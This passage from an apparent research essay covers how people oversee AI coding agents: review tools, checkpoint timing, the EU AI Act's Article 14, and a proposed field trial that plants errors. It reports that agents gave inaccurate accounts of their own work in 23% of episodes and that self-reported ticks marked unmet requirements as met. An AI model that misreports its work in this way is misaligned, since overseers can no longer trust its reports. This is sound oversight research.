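People asked for more substantial changes with Waypoint, and 15 of the 16 thought it gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. Yet they scored about the same with or without it on a quiz about the plan and the code. Agents then carried out all 32 plans, and every result passed the researchers' tests, as did 16 versions that agents wrote without a plan. The study therefore doesn't show that ten extra minutes of review produced better software, although the tests were too easy to reveal much. One result that passed had no web or mobile pages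 because the agent had stopped after finishing the server code.

A recurring problem is that people become more confident without judging any better. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people the answers and action logs of a web-search agent and asked them whether each answer was right. For half of the answers, people also saw a list of the agent's assumptions and a list of the task's requirements, each requirement marked with a green tick, a question mark or a red cross. People who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with these lists, compared with 271 seconds without them.

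Overall accuracy rose from 35 of 48 judgements to 37 of 48. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers in both conditions, so the gain came from people rejecting two fewer right answers. When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the lists than without them (4.8 against 3.6 out of 7). The ticks reflected the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick.

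The example tool therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's reports for anything it can check itself. Inaccurate reports by agents about their own work made up 23% of Tang and colleagues' episodes. For each requirement, the tool shows the test that covers it and the test's result, rather than a tick from the agent, and it marks any requirement that no test covers.

That mark could help with the step where people most often go wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with basic to advanced Python skills completed short programming tasks with an agent. The researchers traced what happened in 71 tasks where the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect.

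| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it after such a check | 26 |

Two more people fixed the defect in other ways, for a total of 28 out of 71. The largest group of people who failed had checked, but only by rerunning a supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. Of the 43 people who failed, 34 rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A line such as "no test covers refunds" would show them where to look, though Dissanayake and colleagues did not test such a feature.

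How a tool displays code also matters. Agents usually show changes as a diff, a list of added and deleted lines. *AgentClick* (2026) points out that a long diff is hard to read and leaves out the surrounding code. Even so, developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secret files without close review. Careful people may simply do both kinds of checking, but the finding is also consistent with the idea that people review better when they have something concrete to check.

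### How often to ask

A tool that asks about every step wastes the programmer's time, and a tool that asks only at the end lets an early mistake spoil everything built on it. Suppose a task has $n$ steps of $s$ seconds each, each step goes wrong with probability $p$, and the programmer spends $c$ seconds on a check after every $k$ steps. If a check finds a mistake, the agent repeats those $k$ steps. The expected time is

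$$T=\frac{n}{k}\cdot\frac{ks+c}{(1-p)^{k}}$$

With 30 steps of 20 seconds, a 3% chance of error per step and 30 seconds per check, the result is as follows.

| Check after every | Expected time |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 25.8 min |
| 3 steps | 16.4 min |
| 6 steps | 15.0 min |
| 15 steps | 17.4 min |
| 30 steps (only at the end) | 26.2 min |

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) used a more detailed model of this kind to place checkpoints, based on how eight people found and repaired agents' mistakes. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with intermediate checks than with one check at the end, and 39 people preferred the intermediate checks. The experiment didn't include a version with a check after every step.

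The calculation assumes that the programmer always finds the mistake when checking. If people find only some mistakes, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, a mistake can pass several checkpoints, so what the programmer sees at each checkpoint matters as much as the spacing between them. In the example, the tool pauses once, after the database change, because the server code and the web page both depend on it.

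Developers also want agents to pause when the stakes are high. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. Of the 21 engineers Shukla and colleagues asked, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two preferred them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

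Developers readily ignore AI code reviewers that give them too much to read. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) studied projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that developers changed their code after 60% of valid comments from people but only 0.9% to 19.2% of valid comments from AI tools. Short comments attached to a specific place in the code led to changes more often than general ones. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) found that AI reviewers that comment more cover more problems, but developers ignore more of those reviewers' comments. Monitors of rare events face the same tradeoff between missed harm and false alarms.

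Shukla and colleagues tried to avoid a fixed setting by building an agent that learns from each approval or refusal when to ask again. They tested it on 11 changes to a program, using simulated histories of a cautious and a permissive developer. An AI model decided which changes deserved a check-in. For the cautious developer, the learning agent asked six times and covered all four changes that deserved a check-in, while Claude Code with written rules asked twice and missed two of them. For the permissive developer, no change deserved a check-in, but the learning agent still asked four times.

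No real developer took part in the simulation, and it didn't include programmers who approve requests without reading them. Real programmers might do this, which would teach the agent to ask less. The example tool should therefore learn only from decisions that show some sign of attention, such as opening the change before approving it, and should never learn to stop asking about irreversible actions.

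### Updates and a fallback

When the agent or the tool changes version, the programmer may no longer be right about when it makes mistakes, as in the assembly-line game. Before switching, the example tool runs the last month's recorded actions through the new version and lists those it would treat differently. If the list shows, for example, that the old version asked her before every change to the orders table and the new one doesn't, she can keep the old rule for that table.

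A tool that learns from its user is harder to keep stable, because it can change a little every day. Shukla and colleagues let developers view what the agent has learned and withdraw any single permission. This makes the changes visible, but nobody has yet shown that users check them.

If the tool crashes or can't classify an action, the agent pauses and the programmer gets a plain list of changed files, each with an undo. The list uses no AI, so it can fail in few ways and works the same after every update. It should also show which actions the agent had finished and which it had only started, because a person who suddenly has to take over, like the plant operators Bainbridge described, otherwise has little information to work from. Using the list occasionally would keep the programmer in practice.

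### What European law asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements similar to some of these for high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It wouldn't normally apply to the example, because writing software for a shop isn't a listed use, but it would apply to an AI system that screens job applicants.

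The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers have to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

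- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

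These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues. The delay allows time to prepare the standards that companies need, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a notice on the political agreement.

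Article 14 covers the requirements for visible signals and a fast way to stop, and partly covers the one for undo. It sets no limit on alerts or effort. It requires that people stay aware of over-reliance, but this may not make them more careful, since developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of security problems with agents were no more careful in approving actions. The article also requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but it gives no way to measure whether they do.

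### Measuring use and detection together

A simple measure of an oversight tool's effectiveness is the share of cases in which people use it multiplied by the share of errors they catch when they do. A tool that catches 90% of errors but is used in 30% of cases catches 27% overall. One that catches 60% and is used in 95% of cases catches 57%, more than twice as many.

This assumes that errors are spread evenly. If people choose when to use the tool, the number that matters is the share of errors, not of cases, that fall where they use it. With $r$ for that share and $d$ for the share caught with the tool, the tool catches $rd$. People also catch some errors without it. If they catch a share $b$ on their own, the total is

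$$rd+(1-r)b$$

In the table, $b$ is 40%, close to the share of defects that people fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' study (28 of 71). The other numbers are illustrative.

| Tool and how people use it | Errors in cases where they use it, $r$ | Caught with the tool, $rd$ | Caught in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60%, used on 95% of cases | 95% | 57% | 59% |
| Catches 90%, used on 30% of cases at random | 30% | 27% | 55% |
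| Catches 90%, used on the riskiest 30% | 80% | 72% | 80% |
| Catches 90%, used on 30%, mostly easy cases | 10% | 9% | 45% |

The thorough but seldom-used tool is the best or worst choice in this table, depending on which cases people use it for. It is better than the other tool when the 30% of cases in which people use it contain more than 38% of the errors. Counting the errors people catch unaided also shrinks the gap between the first two rows from 30 percentage points to four, so a comparison that ignores $b$ can exaggerate the benefit of a popular tool.

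It is uncertain whether programmers pick the right cases. Developers whom Felder and colleagues interviewed planned more carefully when a task was large, unfamiliar or sensitive. But in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to review actions less before approving them. For six of seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems gave approval without close review more often than other developers did. The example tool therefore always opens the full review for irreversible actions and changes to customer data, and lets the programmer choose elsewhere.

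"Used" also needs a strict definition. Opening the review and closing it a second later shouldn't count, just as hours of wear are a poor measure of how much someone uses a prosthesis. Rates of use are hard to compare between workplaces. *CodeReviewBench* found that the share of AI reviews that developers responded to ranged from about 32% to 61% between tools, mostly because some tools run inside automated systems where few people reply.

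The measure leaves out time and false alarms, which determine whether people keep the tool. It should therefore be used alongside a daily value calculation, like the one for prostheses, that compares the minutes people spend on the tool with the repair time it saves.

### A field trial

Nearly all the interface studies lasted an hour or two, so they can't show whether people would keep using the tools. A trial in which programmers used the tool in their ordinary work, on their own projects, for at least eight weeks could show this. It would also reduce the effects of novelty and of the extra care people take when a researcher is watching.

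Longer studies are feasible. *Working Through Representation* (2026) followed people for three months as they used a new workspace for AI agents. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers didn't read most of what they produced. But all the participants already used agents daily and none dropped out, so the researchers had no one to ask why people stop.

Researchers can count missed errors if they plant them, because in ordinary work nobody knows how many errors go unnoticed. The planted errors have to look like the agent's own mistakes. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) used an AI model to make small changes to the meaning of agents' code and write tests that confirmed each change, and people then reviewed the results. If a programmer missed a planted error during a trial, the software would remove it before the code reached customers.

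Comparing two tools takes more planted errors than it might seem. If people catch 57% of errors with one tool and 45% with another, detecting that difference reliably takes about 270 planted errors per tool. With 20 programmers on each tool for eight weeks, each programmer would get fewer than two a week, which is rare enough not to change how they work. Some people catch far more errors than others, so a careful trial would plan for more programmers.

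Telling people about the planted errors is necessary for consent, but it makes them more suspicious. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed. One participant said "there might be a trap in the questions". Everyone in the trial should therefore get the same warning, and nobody should learn their results until the end. Catch rates will still be somewhat higher than in normal work, but the comparison between tools will be fair.

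Logs of use and time avoid relying on people's memory, which made the diaries of prosthesis users unreliable. The most useful thing to record is how each person's behaviour changes from week to week. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking whether people disagree with the agent less often over time, and comparing the agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions. A falling rate of disagreement could mean that the agent has improved or that people have stopped reading, and the planted errors help distinguish the two. If people also catch fewer of those errors, the cause is probably inattention.

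The trial needs a simpler tool for comparison, such as the plain list of changes with an undo for each. Without it, the researchers might credit the new tool with improvements that any extra attention to the agent's work would have produced. The researchers should assign the tools at random, since people who volunteer for the complex one are probably keener on it. In the final few weeks, participants could choose either tool or neither. That would measure abandonment directly and show whether people choose the tool they catch more errors with.

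Some people will stop before then, and the researchers should interview them within days, while they still remember why. Surveys of clinic patients missed people who had given up their prostheses, and a trial that studies only those who finish would repeat the mistake. The analysis also has to include everyone who started. If half of the programmers switch the tool off in the third week, the trial should still count how many of the errors planted in their later work they catch without it.
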